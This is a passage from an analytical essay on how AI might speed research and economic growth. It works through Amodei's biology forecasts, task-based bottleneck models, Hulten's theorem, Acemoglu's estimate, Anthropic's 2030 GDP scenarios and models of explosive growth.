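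One can make such an estimate by dividing the text that all the chips can produce per second by the amount a person gets through in a second of thinking. The result is the number of copies multiplied by their speed relative to a human, so running more copies means running each one more slowly. Chips that can run a million copies at 100 times human speed could instead run roughly ten million at 10 times. More skilled models also tend to be slower because they are larger. According to Amodei, faster chips had roughly offset this slowdown by 2024.

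### Why the second million adds less than the first

The calculation assumes that a billion researchers' worth of thinking is a hundred times as useful as ten million researchers' worth. The gain is probably smaller, because some copies would duplicate others' work. Suppose a field has 1,000 promising ideas and each copy picks one at random. A thousand copies will try about 632 different ideas, and ten thousand will try practically all 1,000. Ten times as many copies therefore cover only 1.6 times as many ideas.

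Copies of the same model might do even worse, since they are likely to choose the same ideas. Coordination would help, and Amodei expects the copies to collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups trained for particular tasks. A thousand copies could cover the whole list by dividing it up, but the other nine thousand would then have nothing new to try until somebody came up with more ideas.

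It isn't clear how quickly the returns fall. If useful work grew with the square root of the number of copies, a hundred times as many copies per dollar would do only ten times as much work. λ would then be 2.5 instead of 25, and tenfold progress would be impossible even with full coverage.

Making a system faster wastes less work than running more copies of it. A system that thinks 100 times as fast can learn from its first attempt before starting the next, while 100 copies that start together can't learn from each other's first attempts before making their own. This could matter a great deal in mathematics, but less in a biology laboratory, where even a faster system has to wait for cells to grow.

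Suppose a ten-year project consists of six years of thinking and four years of waiting for experiments. If the thinking goes 100 times as fast, the project still takes just over four years, so it finishes about 2.5 times as fast. To finish ten times as fast, the waiting would have to take less than a year. Running projects side by side can still increase the number that finish each year. A field that starts ten times as many of these projects will get ten times as many results after an initial wait of about four years.

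In fields that test their ideas on computers, including AI research itself, the same chips also have to run both the researchers and the experiments. Suppose a laboratory splits its chips equally between the two, then raises the researchers' share to 90 percent. It now has 1.8 times as many researchers but a fifth as many experiments. If both matter equally and σ is 0.5, progress falls to 36 percent of what it was. The loss would be smaller if clever researchers could make up for missing experiments, but people disagree about how far they can.

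### What limits intelligence, and what Amodei expects anyway

Amodei calls this problem the "marginal returns to intelligence". An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and he thinks we should similarly ask what else would limit progress once intelligence is abundant. He rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He says his list of limits is a guess.

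| Limit | Example | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace | Cell experiments that replace animal experiments |
| Lack of data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them | Building a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Inherent complexity | Chaotic systems defeat prediction beyond a short time | Very little for chaos, but better measuring tools for biology |
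| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Better trial systems, or places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

In the task model, most of these limits keep h high because they leave work that people or slow equipment must still do. Amodei expects the limits to severely restrict what intelligence can achieve at first, but less as AI finds ways around them. The model takes coverage as given, whereas Amodei expects a high λ to raise it eventually.

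He forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI arriving. He bases this on the role of major discoveries, often tools such as CRISPR gene editing or a new kind of microscope. He estimates that these occur about once a year and arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks that having many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as frequent, and that most of the rest of biology and medicine follows from them.

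Some of his evidence is persuasive. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could edit genes in general, which does look like a shortage of insight. He also notes that a small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly. He takes this as a sign of skill, though it could partly be because successful researchers get better laboratories. Another of his examples, the mRNA vaccine, seems to point the other way, since a lack of support from other scientists held it back, and more geniuses would not obviously have fixed that.

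Amodei's estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that everything else follows from the big discoveries. Suppose they account for exactly half of progress, AI makes them ten times as fast, and the other half continues at its old pace. Adding the two halves makes progress 5.5 times as fast. If the halves are complements and we take the harmonic mean, progress is only 1.8 times as fast. Amodei's tenfold speedup is possible only if faster tools also speed up the work that uses them.

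Millions of genius-level systems might be enough, because better tools and better choices of experiment can reduce the laboratory work each discovery requires. Jones's formula leaves this out by holding the productivity of the remaining human work fixed. If AI halved the human work needed per discovery, then with unlimited λ the effect would be the same as doubling the research budget, and the share of tasks AI must take over for tenfold progress would fall from 53 to 33 percent. I think this is the best argument for Amodei's side, although nobody can say in advance whether the saving would be a half or a tenth.

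He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year, mainly because some discoveries have to come before others. If a century of biology included ten discoveries that had to be made in sequence, each needing at least six months of experiments, they would take at least five years, however intelligent the systems were. Many discoveries do not depend on each other, so he thinks much of the work could happen in parallel alongside such sequences.

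Amodei thinks AI at the level of a Nobel Prize winner would probably build still more powerful AI, but he expects the same limits to make this matter less than one might imagine. The table of λ values supports him as long as task coverage stays fixed, but not if the better systems are also much better at inventing robots or removing the need for experiments.

### How much economic growth he expects

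Amodei's growth figures are less clear than his forecast for biology. In 2024 he described 20 percent annual growth as a "dream scenario" for the developing world. Half would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, and half from the spread of new technology. As a precedent, he cited several East Asian economies that sustained growth of around 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century. Those countries could copy existing technology from elsewhere, which the richest countries can't do.

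In January 2026, Amodei said the earlier essay had suggested that sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year may be possible, but he did not limit this to poor countries, as the essay had. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* attributes a range of 10 to 15 percent to him. Except for the 20 percent upper end, these figures are below the 20 to 30 percent that Cotra requires for transformative AI. Amodei can therefore believe that powerful AI will be transformative for biology, in Jones's sense, without believing it will make the whole economy grow ten times as fast.

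Amodei's other essays from 2026 are bolder about timing. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely within a year or two if existing trends continued, and that it could bring "extremely rapid and robust economic growth". By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believed that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. The 2024 forecast counted from the arrival of powerful AI, so counting from September 2026 implies an earlier date for the cures unless powerful AI had already arrived. In the same September essay, he argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models.

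### Mathematics and drug development

Jones expects that superintelligence could speed up pure mathematics enormously but drug development only modestly, because so much of drug development consists of experiments.

As an illustration, suppose AI takes over 95 percent of human tasks in a field like mathematics but 40 percent in a field like drug development, where half of the existing equipment also stays as it is. Both fields otherwise start from Jones's values, with σ = 0.5.

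| AI's work per dollar, compared with a researcher | Progress in a field like mathematics | Progress in a field like drug development |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 37 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast |
| 1,000 times | 180 times | 2.9 times |
| Unlimited | 900 times | 3.1 times |

The coverage figures are invented, and the mathematical results should not be taken too seriously, but the pattern does not depend on the exact values. Going from 100 to 1,000 times as much work per dollar multiplies mathematical progress by almost five but increases progress in drug development by about a sixth.

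AI has already contributed to mathematical research. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter in June 2026 that the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved a conjecture, open since 2008, about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. A proof like this doesn't require lab experiments or clinical trials. But we can't infer from one solved problem how much faster the field is moving, since mathematicians also solve old problems without AI.

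New drugs have to go through clinical trials. In 2024, Amodei argued that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so it takes a huge study to detect the benefit. Covid vaccines worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. He thought delays of about a year per drug were compatible with his forecast.

By June 2026 Amodei was more worried about drug regulation. He wrote that drugs typically take 7 to 8 years to get through the American or European regulatory process, and warned that AI would overload the system without reform. At that pace, a drug that entered the process three years after powerful AI arrived would reach patients 10 or 11 years after its arrival, at or just past the end of his 5-to-10-year forecast.

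He suggests that regulators prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some tests. AI might predict whether a drug is toxic without tests on several animal species, choose doses more accurately, or replace part of the control group in a trial. In the task model, each of these changes raises coverage by moving work from the laboratory or hospital to the computer. Raising λ would not do this, nor would faster approval of tests that still take years to run.

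Robots are another way to raise coverage. Amodei's "virtual biologist" is an AI system that designs experiments and has robots or people carry them out, much as a senior scientist directs graduate students. Any experimental work that people do still counts towards h. Using robots instead lets AI take over more of the research, but the gain depends on what the robots cost.

Suppose that robots take over another 40 percent of human tasks in the drug example, while AI does 100 times as much per dollar as a researcher at its own tasks. If the robots cost as much as technicians, progress stays 2.5 times as fast. If they do the work for a quarter of the price, progress becomes 4.1 times as fast, and at a hundredth of the price, 6.7 times as fast. Robots can also run more experiments at once and work through the night, but they can't make a two-week cell culture finish in a day.

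### Ideas that nobody puts to use

In *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, Nathan Goldschlag and Adam Ozimek, economists at the Economic Innovation Group, argue that even a large number of new ideas might do little for growth if firms do not use them. They begin with Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, in which growth equals the number of researchers multiplied by how productive each one is. The share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity growth was weak.

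A well-known explanation is that ideas are getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that it takes 18 times as much research to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip as it did in 1971. If that is the main problem, millions of artificial researchers would address it directly by supplying the additional research.

Goldschlag and Ozimek doubt that a shortage of ideas is what holds back growth. They cite a study by Goldschlag, Teresa Fort and others that used more than four decades of data on firms. It found that firms were getting at least as many ideas per research dollar as before, and that the link between ideas and a firm's growth was fairly stable. Growth had slowed because of a decline that affected all firms, regardless of their ideas. Causes suggested by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG) include slower spread of ideas from leading firms to the rest,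 slower growth of the labour force, and large firms using political connections to protect themselves.

This is a good reason not to treat research as the only bottleneck, but I don't think it shows that extra ideas would be wasted. If each idea still helps a firm grow about as much as it used to, ten times as many ideas should help a great deal, even with a general decline. A better objection is that results for single firms may not hold for the whole economy. A firm with a new product can grow by taking customers from a rival, which does much less for the economy than for the firm. The historical data also include nothing close to a tenfold increase in ideas, so the link between ideas and firm growth could weaken long before then. Goldschlag and Ozimek themselves allow that AI's ideas might increase growth.

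Amodei acknowledges that technologies that work aren't always widely used, and says regulation or misplaced fears held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. He thinks medicine is different because people generally use new drugs once they exist. In business more widely, he expects startups to help lagging firms adopt AI, or to replace those that don't.

That reply depends on new firms forming and growing quickly, and EIG cites research showing that both have become less common in America. Slower growth in the workforce since the 1970s seems to be an important reason for the fall in startups. AI could partly offset this because founders would need fewer employees. Amodei points to teams of a few people that already have hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. AI would help less where the obstacle is a permit or a politically connected competitor.

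## How much ordinary work must AI do by 2030 for growth to reach 15 percent?

For growth to reach 15 percent by 2030, AI would have to do about 30 percent of all paid human work, according to a model of the American economy that Anthropic published in September 2026. That is roughly half of today's office and professional work, and AI would also have to cut the cost of that work by more than half. Growth of 15 percent would probably not last, because in the model it happens when AI's share of human work almost doubles within a year. Growth would fall back once that share stopped rising.

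Research is such a small part of the economy that most of AI's effect on GDP over the next few years has to come from ordinary work such as bookkeeping, contracts and customer service. Better research may matter more in the long run, but discoveries take time to build up. In Anthropic's model, they add well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030.

### Hulten's theorem

For small changes, coverage, use share and gain per task multiply together. This rule is an application of Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under the theorem, TFP rises by a task's share of spending times the fall in its cost.

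The rule works because firms already divide their spending about as well as they can. When a task gets slightly cheaper, they adjust their spending a little, but the adjustment gains them almost nothing beyond the savings on the task itself. The theorem assumes that markets are efficient and that doubling all inputs doubles output.

AI's effect on TFP is the same whether it replaces a worker or only helps one, because a contract review that costs a third less saves the same money either way. But the distinction matters a great deal for wages, and also for GDP.

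### Acemoglu's small number

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, used the theorem in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) to argue that AI's effect over ten years would be small. He started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by wages. He then assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, which comes to 4.6 percent of all tasks.

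Experiments with customer service agents and office writers suggested that AI saves around 27 percent of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of a typical task, so the total cost of the affected tasks falls by about 15 percent. Multiplying 0.15 by 0.046, the affected tasks' share of GDP, gives a 0.7 percent rise in TFP over ten years. TFP normally grows by more than that in a single year, so the gain would be hard to notice.

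The result is small mainly because it assumes firms use AI for only 4.6 percent of tasks. If they used it for every task it could affect, or 20 percent of all tasks, the same calculation would give 3 percent.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this calculation leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy. For example, productivity growth might double if more fields of research came to rely on heavy computing. This objection is stronger over several decades than over ten years, because extra research takes time to raise productivity.

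Acemoglu doesn't seem to treat his estimate as a limit on what AI could ever do. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), he was among more than 200 economists, executives and researchers who signed an open letter in July. They urged policymakers to study AI's likely effects before it brings a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution".

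### Three scenarios for 2030

Anthropic's model starts from the same arithmetic but allows much larger inputs. Its authors are Anton Korinek, Chad Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory. Anthropic sells AI and benefits when people expect a lot from it, although the extreme scenario also has 12 percent unemployment, which makes AI less appealing. Outside economists, including Acemoglu, commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

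The model assumes that AI can take on tasks only in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 percent of American workers. Workers in all other jobs, such as cooks, drivers and builders, keep all their tasks. Each scenario assumes values for the start of 2030, with coverage measured as a share of the work people did before AI, weighted by wages.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
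|---|---|---|---|
| Task coverage | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Use share | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Human work that AI does or helps with | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Gain per task, in logs | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| The same gain as a fall in cost | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Part of this work that AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
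| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Without AI, GDP would grow by 2 percent a year. The substantial scenario roughly matches forecasts by banks and consultancies in 2023, when Goldman Sachs economists expected AI to add about 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. It is also close to what the median American adult's answers imply in a survey Anthropic ran alongside the model.

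The paper uses the substantial scenario as its worked example. AI is able to do 30 percent of human work, people use it in 40 percent of those cases, and the cost falls by 0.45 in logs. Labour earns 60 percent of all income, so these savings apply to only 60 percent of the economy's spending. Hulten's theorem gives

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or a rise in TFP of about 3.2 percent. The exact solution is 2.9 percent. The theorem would be exactly right if the cheaper tasks kept the same share of spending, which happens when σ is 1. If firms instead went on using every task in the same proportions, 7.2 percent of their spending would become 36 percent cheaper, and total costs would fall by only 2.6 percent. At σ = 0.5, the value in the model, the answer lies between the two.

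Bottlenecks make little difference here. In the extreme scenario, cheaper work raises TFP by 13 percent if σ is 0.5, by 12 percent if it is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, and by 11 percent if it is close to 0. The differences are small because AI makes the work it takes on about 2.2 times as productive per dollar, far below the tenfold or hundredfold improvements that make bottlenecks so important in research.

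Coverage, the use share and the gain multiply together, so two people who disagree only moderately about each could expect very different economies. The product of the three factors is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, although no single factor is more than three times as large.

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate. AI takes on 4 percent of human work, compared with 4.6 percent in his estimate, and TFP rises by 0.7 percent in both. But he expected this to take ten years, while in the model it happens by 2030.

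Highly capable AI has no effect in the model if nobody uses it, as Korinek pointed out in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). In the extreme scenario, people still don't use AI for 40 percent of the work it could do. Using it for all of that work would add more than extending its coverage to every remaining cognitive task.

Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) described the extreme scenario as one in which AI performs nearly a third of the economy's work. That is right if "work" means only what people do. If it also includes what machines and buildings already contribute, AI takes over tasks that accounted for 18 percent of spending.

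### Why GDP rises more than productivity

In the extreme scenario, TFP ends up 13.4 percent higher than it would be without AI, and GDP 32.4 percent higher. GDP rises more because of extra capital, such as data centres and computers.

Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a year in wages for reviewing contracts. In the extreme scenario, AI can do the same reviews for about $45,000. In the model, a dollar's worth of equipment costs 11.5 cents a year to rent, so $45,000 pays for about $390,000 of equipment. The $55,000 saving raises TFP. But the economy also has $390,000 more equipment, and the people who used to review contracts can produce something else once they find new jobs.

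In a rough breakdown of the extreme scenario, higher TFP multiplies GDP by 1.13. The capital stock is 56 percent larger and capital's share of income rises from 40 to 55 percent, which together multiply GDP by about 1.24. Higher unemployment then reduces GDP by about 5 percent. The three effects combined multiply GDP by 1.33, close to the paper's 1.32.

Some of the additional output only replaces equipment that wears out. At the paper's depreciation rate of 5 percent a year, output net of these replacements rises by about 27 percent, not 32. Computer chips become obsolete much faster, so the true increase would probably be lower.

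The result therefore depends heavily on how easily the economy can add capital. In the main version, the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in the rent its owners can charge. The paper also gives results for other values, with AI unchanged. All results below are for the extreme scenario in 2030, compared with no AI.

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in rent | Capital stock | GDP | Average wage |
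|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +34% | +21% | −9% |
| 3% | +56% | +32% | +10% |
| 6% | +67% | +37% | +18% |
| Unlimited | +82% | +43% | +30% |

The same AI can raise GDP by 21 or 43 percent, depending on the supply of capital. Wages vary even more. When equipment is scarce, its owners can charge high rents, and workers are poorer on average than they would be without AI.

Workers can also lose when AI automates a lot of work but saves little on each task. In one example from the paper, AI is as capable and as widely used as in the substantial scenario, but it does 90 percent of its work without human help, no new human tasks appear and capital is scarce. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, but total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of what GDP would have been.

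Anthropic's economists acknowledge that their main value of 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose it because automated office work mostly needs computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and firms can build in a year or two.

But the model's capital stock is about 3.5 times annual GDP, so increasing it by 56 percent by 2030 would mean adding roughly $65 trillion of equipment and buildings in the United States. Over three and a half years, that would take about half of GDP every year, on top of normal investment. The model doesn't include saving decisions, so it can't be used to judge whether anyone would finance this. The 21 percent rise in GDP may be a better guide to what AI of this kind could achieve by 2030, though even that requires about $39 trillion of extra capital.

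How quickly wages adjust matters less for GDP. If pay in cognitive occupations falls immediately when demand for those workers falls, GDP rises by 37 percent in the extreme scenario. If pay hardly adjusts, more people lose their jobs and the gain is 29 percent.

### Why growth would not stay at 15 percent

AI that does 30 percent of human work raises the level of output once, as infinite software would. Growth depends on how quickly coverage, the use share and the gain per task rise.

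In the extreme scenario, coverage rises from 41 to 50 percent during 2029, the use share from 42 to 60 percent and the gain from 0.70 to 0.80. AI's share of human work therefore rises from 17 to 30 percent, and the product of coverage, use share and gain doubles. GDP grows by 15.4 percent that year. From mid-2026 to the start of 2030, growth averages about 10 percent a year.

Coverage and the use share both follow S-shaped curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, then flatten near a limit. The limit is 62 percent for coverage, because AI does no physical work in the model, and 100 percent for the use share. The paper stops at 2030, but we can use its formulas to extend the curves and calculate how much the savings from cheaper work would add to TFP growth each year.

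| Year | AI's share of human work at the end of the year | Percentage points added to TFP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7% | 1.7 |
| 2028 | 17% | 3.8 |
| 2029 | 30% | 6.1 |
| 2030 | 42% | 7.1 |
| 2031 | 51% | 6.5 |
| 2032 | 57% | 5.2 |
| 2034 | 61% | 3.3 |

The effect peaks in 2030 and falls by more than half by 2034, even though AI keeps getting better at each task. By 2034, AI already does nearly all the work it can do in the model. If AI eventually did all cognitive work for free, TFP would be about 2.6 times as high as without AI.

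GDP growth could still briefly rise above 15 percent, because capital and displaced workers take time to catch up with the technology. If people could change jobs instantly, the same equations would give growth of about 22 percent in 2030, falling below 10 percent by 2034. That peak would also require a capital stock more than twice as large as it would have been without AI.

### Is the extreme scenario transformative?

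The paper reports growth of 15.4 percent as a change in logs, which is about 16.6 percent in ordinary terms. This is below the 20 to 30 percent that Cotra requires. An economy that kept growing at 16.6 percent a year would double every four and a half years.

The scenario meets Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's lower threshold of 3 to 5 times normal TFP growth, at least for a year, since TFP growth reaches 7.3 percent instead of 1 percent. The substantial scenario meets neither threshold, since its TFP growth is only 2.3 percent. Its GDP growth of 5.4 percent would still exceed the dot-com boom's peak of 4.7 percent in 1999.

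### What the scenarios leave out

The 2030 values are assumptions, and the paper does not assign probabilities to the scenarios. It estimates the starting values for 2026 from data on how people and firms use AI, but today's data fit all three paths, which hardly differ before 2028. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, the extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI systems and rapid adoption. Some reviewers thought this scenario was better seen as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data.

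The model also leaves out changes in demand. If 12 percent of workers were unemployed, many households would spend less, and firms might then produce less than the model predicts. Building data centres would raise demand by creating jobs and orders during construction. Either effect could change growth in a particular year without changing how much work AI can do.

Several other omissions make the model's growth too low. In the model, machines in use before 2024 don't get better at their existing tasks, although such improvements were an important source of growth in Jones and Tonetti's history of automation. New ideas make people more productive but don't help AI take over more tasks. More than one reviewer thought Anthropic might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress.

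The absence of robots probably matters most after 2030. In the extreme scenario, pay outside cognitive occupations ends up 34 percent higher than it would be without AI, because the economy needs more physical work and AI can't do any of it. Higher pay would give firms a strong reason to buy robots if capable ones were available. Coverage could then rise above 62 percent, and growth could stay high for longer.

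## Does tenfold growth of the whole economy require automating almost everything?

Sustaining tenfold growth for decades would require automating almost everything, but sustaining it for one decade would require less. For the economy to grow 30 percent a year for ten years, machines would have to take over about 70 percent of today's paid human work at σ = 0.5, even if they did that work for free. For thirty years of growth at that rate, the share would be 97 percent. In some models where AI improves itself, such growth can start with far less automation, but if there are bottlenecks, it depends on automation spreading quickly afterwards.

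### How far free office work would go

In Anthropic's model, cognitive work accounts for about 37 percent of spending, and making all of that work free would multiply total factor productivity by about 2.6. GDP could rise by more or less than productivity, because displaced office workers would move into physical jobs, where they would need tools, vehicles and buildings.

Solving the model's equations for this case gives the following results. They include ordinary growth of 2 percent a year and assume that everyone finds a new job.

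| Supply of capital | GDP after ten years, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| No more than without AI | 2.5 times |
| 3% more for each 1% rise in rent (the paper's main assumption) | 7.0 times |
| Unlimited at today's rent | 8.6 times |

The one-time gain from free cognitive work could therefore sustain a decade of growth at Cotra's lower threshold, which requires output to rise 6.2-fold, but not at her higher one, which requires 13.8-fold. With stronger bottlenecks (σ = 0.3), output rises only 4.9-fold even with unlimited capital, which is too little for either threshold.

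To go further, machines have to take over physical work too. Suppose that capital is unlimited and machine work is free. GDP then rises by a factor of

h^(−1/(1−σ))

where h is again the share of today's human tasks that people still do. Everybody crowds into those tasks, and nothing else holds output back. The formula gives the smallest share of human work that machines would have to take over for fast growth to last.

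| How long growth lasts | 20% a year, σ = 0.5 | 20% a year, σ = 0.3 | 30% a year, σ = 0.5 | 30% a year, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 56% | 68% | 70% | 82% |
| 20 years | 80% | 90% | 91% | 97% |
| 30 years | 91% | 97% | 97% | 99.4% |

Each column assumes that machines take over the same percentage of the *remaining* human work every year. Growth of 30 percent requires about 11 percent a year at σ = 0.5 and 16 percent at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti start their simulations of the future at 1.7 percent a year for American private business and 4 percent for an economy that automates as fast as the computer industry did. Even the faster rate is well below what tenfold growth would need. The historical rates rest on ChatGPT's dating of when each task passed to machines, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of several to change the conclusion.

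### Machines that build machines

Fast growth could continue indefinitely if machines did all essential work, including the work of building more machines. In today's economy, adding machines without adding workers soon brings diminishing returns, because somebody has to operate and repair them. A fully automated economy doesn't have this problem. Its growth rate is

(share of output invested) × (output per dollar of capital) − (depreciation)

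Reviewing the economic literature on this case, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating all production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research. They are less confident about automating only research, which would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. Davidson's feedback loop, in which extra output funds more AI systems, works like self-reproducing machines, except that the technology also improves.

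The size of the effect depends on how much the machines cost. In Anthropic's model, capital is worth about 3.5 times annual GDP, so there are about 29 cents of annual output for each dollar of capital. If robots replaced every worker without changing that ratio, an economy that invested 20 percent of its output and lost 5 percent of its capital to depreciation each year would grow by less than 1 percent a year. To grow by 30 percent a year, it would need $1.75 of annual output for each dollar of capital, or 70 cents if it invested half its output.

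Full coverage is therefore not enough, because the machines must also be cheap compared with what they produce. Computers wear out or become obsolete faster than 5 percent a year, which makes this harder. But if machines keep improving, output per dollar of capital rises, and so does the growth rate. Jones and Tonetti find that growth then becomes explosive.

A small amount of human work that machines can never do would eventually end the boom. Jones and Tonetti give several candidates, such as running a kindergarten classroom or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Suppose such tasks make up 5 percent of the total and the other 95 percent become free. At σ = 0.3, output rises by a factor of 3.6 if workers stay where they are, or 72 if they all move into the remaining jobs. A 72-fold increase equals about 16 years of growth at 30 percent a year.

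After that, the economy grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks, a rate Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. As everything else becomes cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on things whose production hardly improves.

Whether the last 5 percent has this effect depends on the kind of work. *We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) distinguishes "bottleneck" from "accessory" work. If the economy grows without limit while the amount of bottleneck work stays fixed, the value of a little more of that work also grows without limit. For accessory work, that value stays bounded, so the economy can keep growing without more of it. The paper's examples of possible bottlenecks include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science, while its possible accessories include fine dining, literature and academic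 economics.

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that AI can eventually do any kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He shows that the economy then automates all bottleneck work, though it may leave some accessory work to people. The number of computers keeps growing while the number of people hardly changes, so the output of any essential task left only to people would fall further and further behind the rest. For this reason, people don't end up specialising in some of the bottleneck tasks the way countries specialise when they trade.

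In Restrepo's model, output eventually grows at the same rate as computing power. He reports that global computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29 percent a year. If that pace continued after AI had automated all the bottlenecks, the whole economy would grow at roughly Davidson's threshold of 30 percent. But computers were a small part of the economy during those years, so spending on them could grow much faster than GDP. Once they produced nearly everything, the economy would have to pay for new ones out of its own output, and the investment formula above would apply.

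Restrepo doesn't require complete automation because he allows for accessory work, which humans can keep doing without holding back growth. In the task formula used so far, every task is a bottleneck when σ is below 1. The economy can grow tenfold faster with human teachers still in every classroom if kindergarten teaching is accessory, but not if parents would pay almost anything for a little more of it.

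### Ideas get harder to find

Better research seems to offer a way around all this, because a discovery can raise productivity everywhere without a new machine for every worker. But ideas get harder to find, which models of growth commonly describe with the equation

growth in ideas = (constant) × (research input) ÷ (stock of ideas)^β

A higher β means that the difficulty rises faster. Anthropic uses 2.86, based on estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, the economy must do about 4.8 percent more research each year to keep ideas growing at their usual 1.67 percent a year. For ideas to grow ten times as fast, it would have to do about 60 percent more each year.

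A one-off tenfold rise in research productivity would therefore fade quickly. With β = 2.86, growth in ideas would jump to 16.7 percent a year, halve within two and a half years, and be only 2.3 times its old rate after a decade. The stock of ideas would eventually be about 2.2 times what it would otherwise have been. An AI that met Benjamin Jones's threshold for tenfold progress in every field and then stopped improving would give the economy a burst of growth lasting a few years.

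Anthropic's research channel adds much less than this by 2030, because AI affects research in the model only by making the economy richer. The research budget is the same share of GDP with or without AI, so in the extreme scenario both end up 32 percent higher. This increase would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10 percent, but that takes decades, and the stock is only 0.6 percent higher by 2030. If research had instead become ten times as productive in mid-2026, the same equation would put the stock about 36 percent higher by 2030.

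Anthropic's economists say their research effect is probably a lower bound. If AI speeds up its own development, users of the model have to include that in their assumptions about how capable AI will be.

### When research feeds back on itself

A permanent acceleration requires research to keep growing fast enough to offset its rising difficulty. Higher output can pay for more research, which produces more ideas and so higher output again. If 1 percent more output leads to less than 1 percent of further output after one round of this loop, the effect dies away. If it leads to more, growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

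Jones and Tonetti call this number Φ and calculate it for two scenarios. The first assumes that machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in American private business. The second assumes that the gap is 9.5 points across the economy, as it has been in the computer industry. Anthropic's equations imply a comparable figure if capital is plentiful.

| Model | Further output from 1% more output |
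|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.35% |
| Jones and Tonetti, continuing the history of private business | 0.95% |
| Jones and Tonetti, every industry like computers | 2.06% |

Ideas are about equally hard to find in both models, with 1 percent more research eventually yielding about a third of a percent more ideas. But in Anthropic's model, 1 percent more ideas makes people 1 percent more productive at everything they do and has no other effect. In Jones and Tonetti's private business version, it makes people only 0.5 percent more productive but machines 4.1 percent more productive. Better machines then take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more machines. In their computer version, 1 percent more ideas improves machines by 10 percent.

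This explains how research can have almost no effect in one model while another produces infinite income. Chad Jones co-wrote both papers, so the contrast reflects the models' purposes more than a disagreement between economists. Anthropic's model stops at 2030 and takes AI's abilities as given, which makes it acceptable for research to have little effect.

Jones and Tonetti credit earlier work with the idea that growth could become explosive, including a 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Chad Jones, which found that this could happen if AI fully automates both production and research. They also cite Davidson's 2021 report, a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and a 2025 model by the research group Epoch AI. They add an estimate of how long an explosion would take, based on the pattern of past automation.

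### A slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti find that if automation continues as it has in private business, growth rises from 2 percent in 2020 to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, people are 13 percent richer than they would have been if growth had stayed constant. For the first 75 years, growth is almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3 percent of tasks forever. Later, growth explodes if machines do every task, but falls towards 0.5 percent if people keep that 3 percent.

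In a middle case, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth then approaches 19 percent a year, close to Cotra's threshold, but takes centuries to get there. That rate depends on the population growing by 1 percent a year forever. Long-run economic growth is proportional to population growth, so if the population grew by a third of a percent a year, the economy would grow by about 6 percent.

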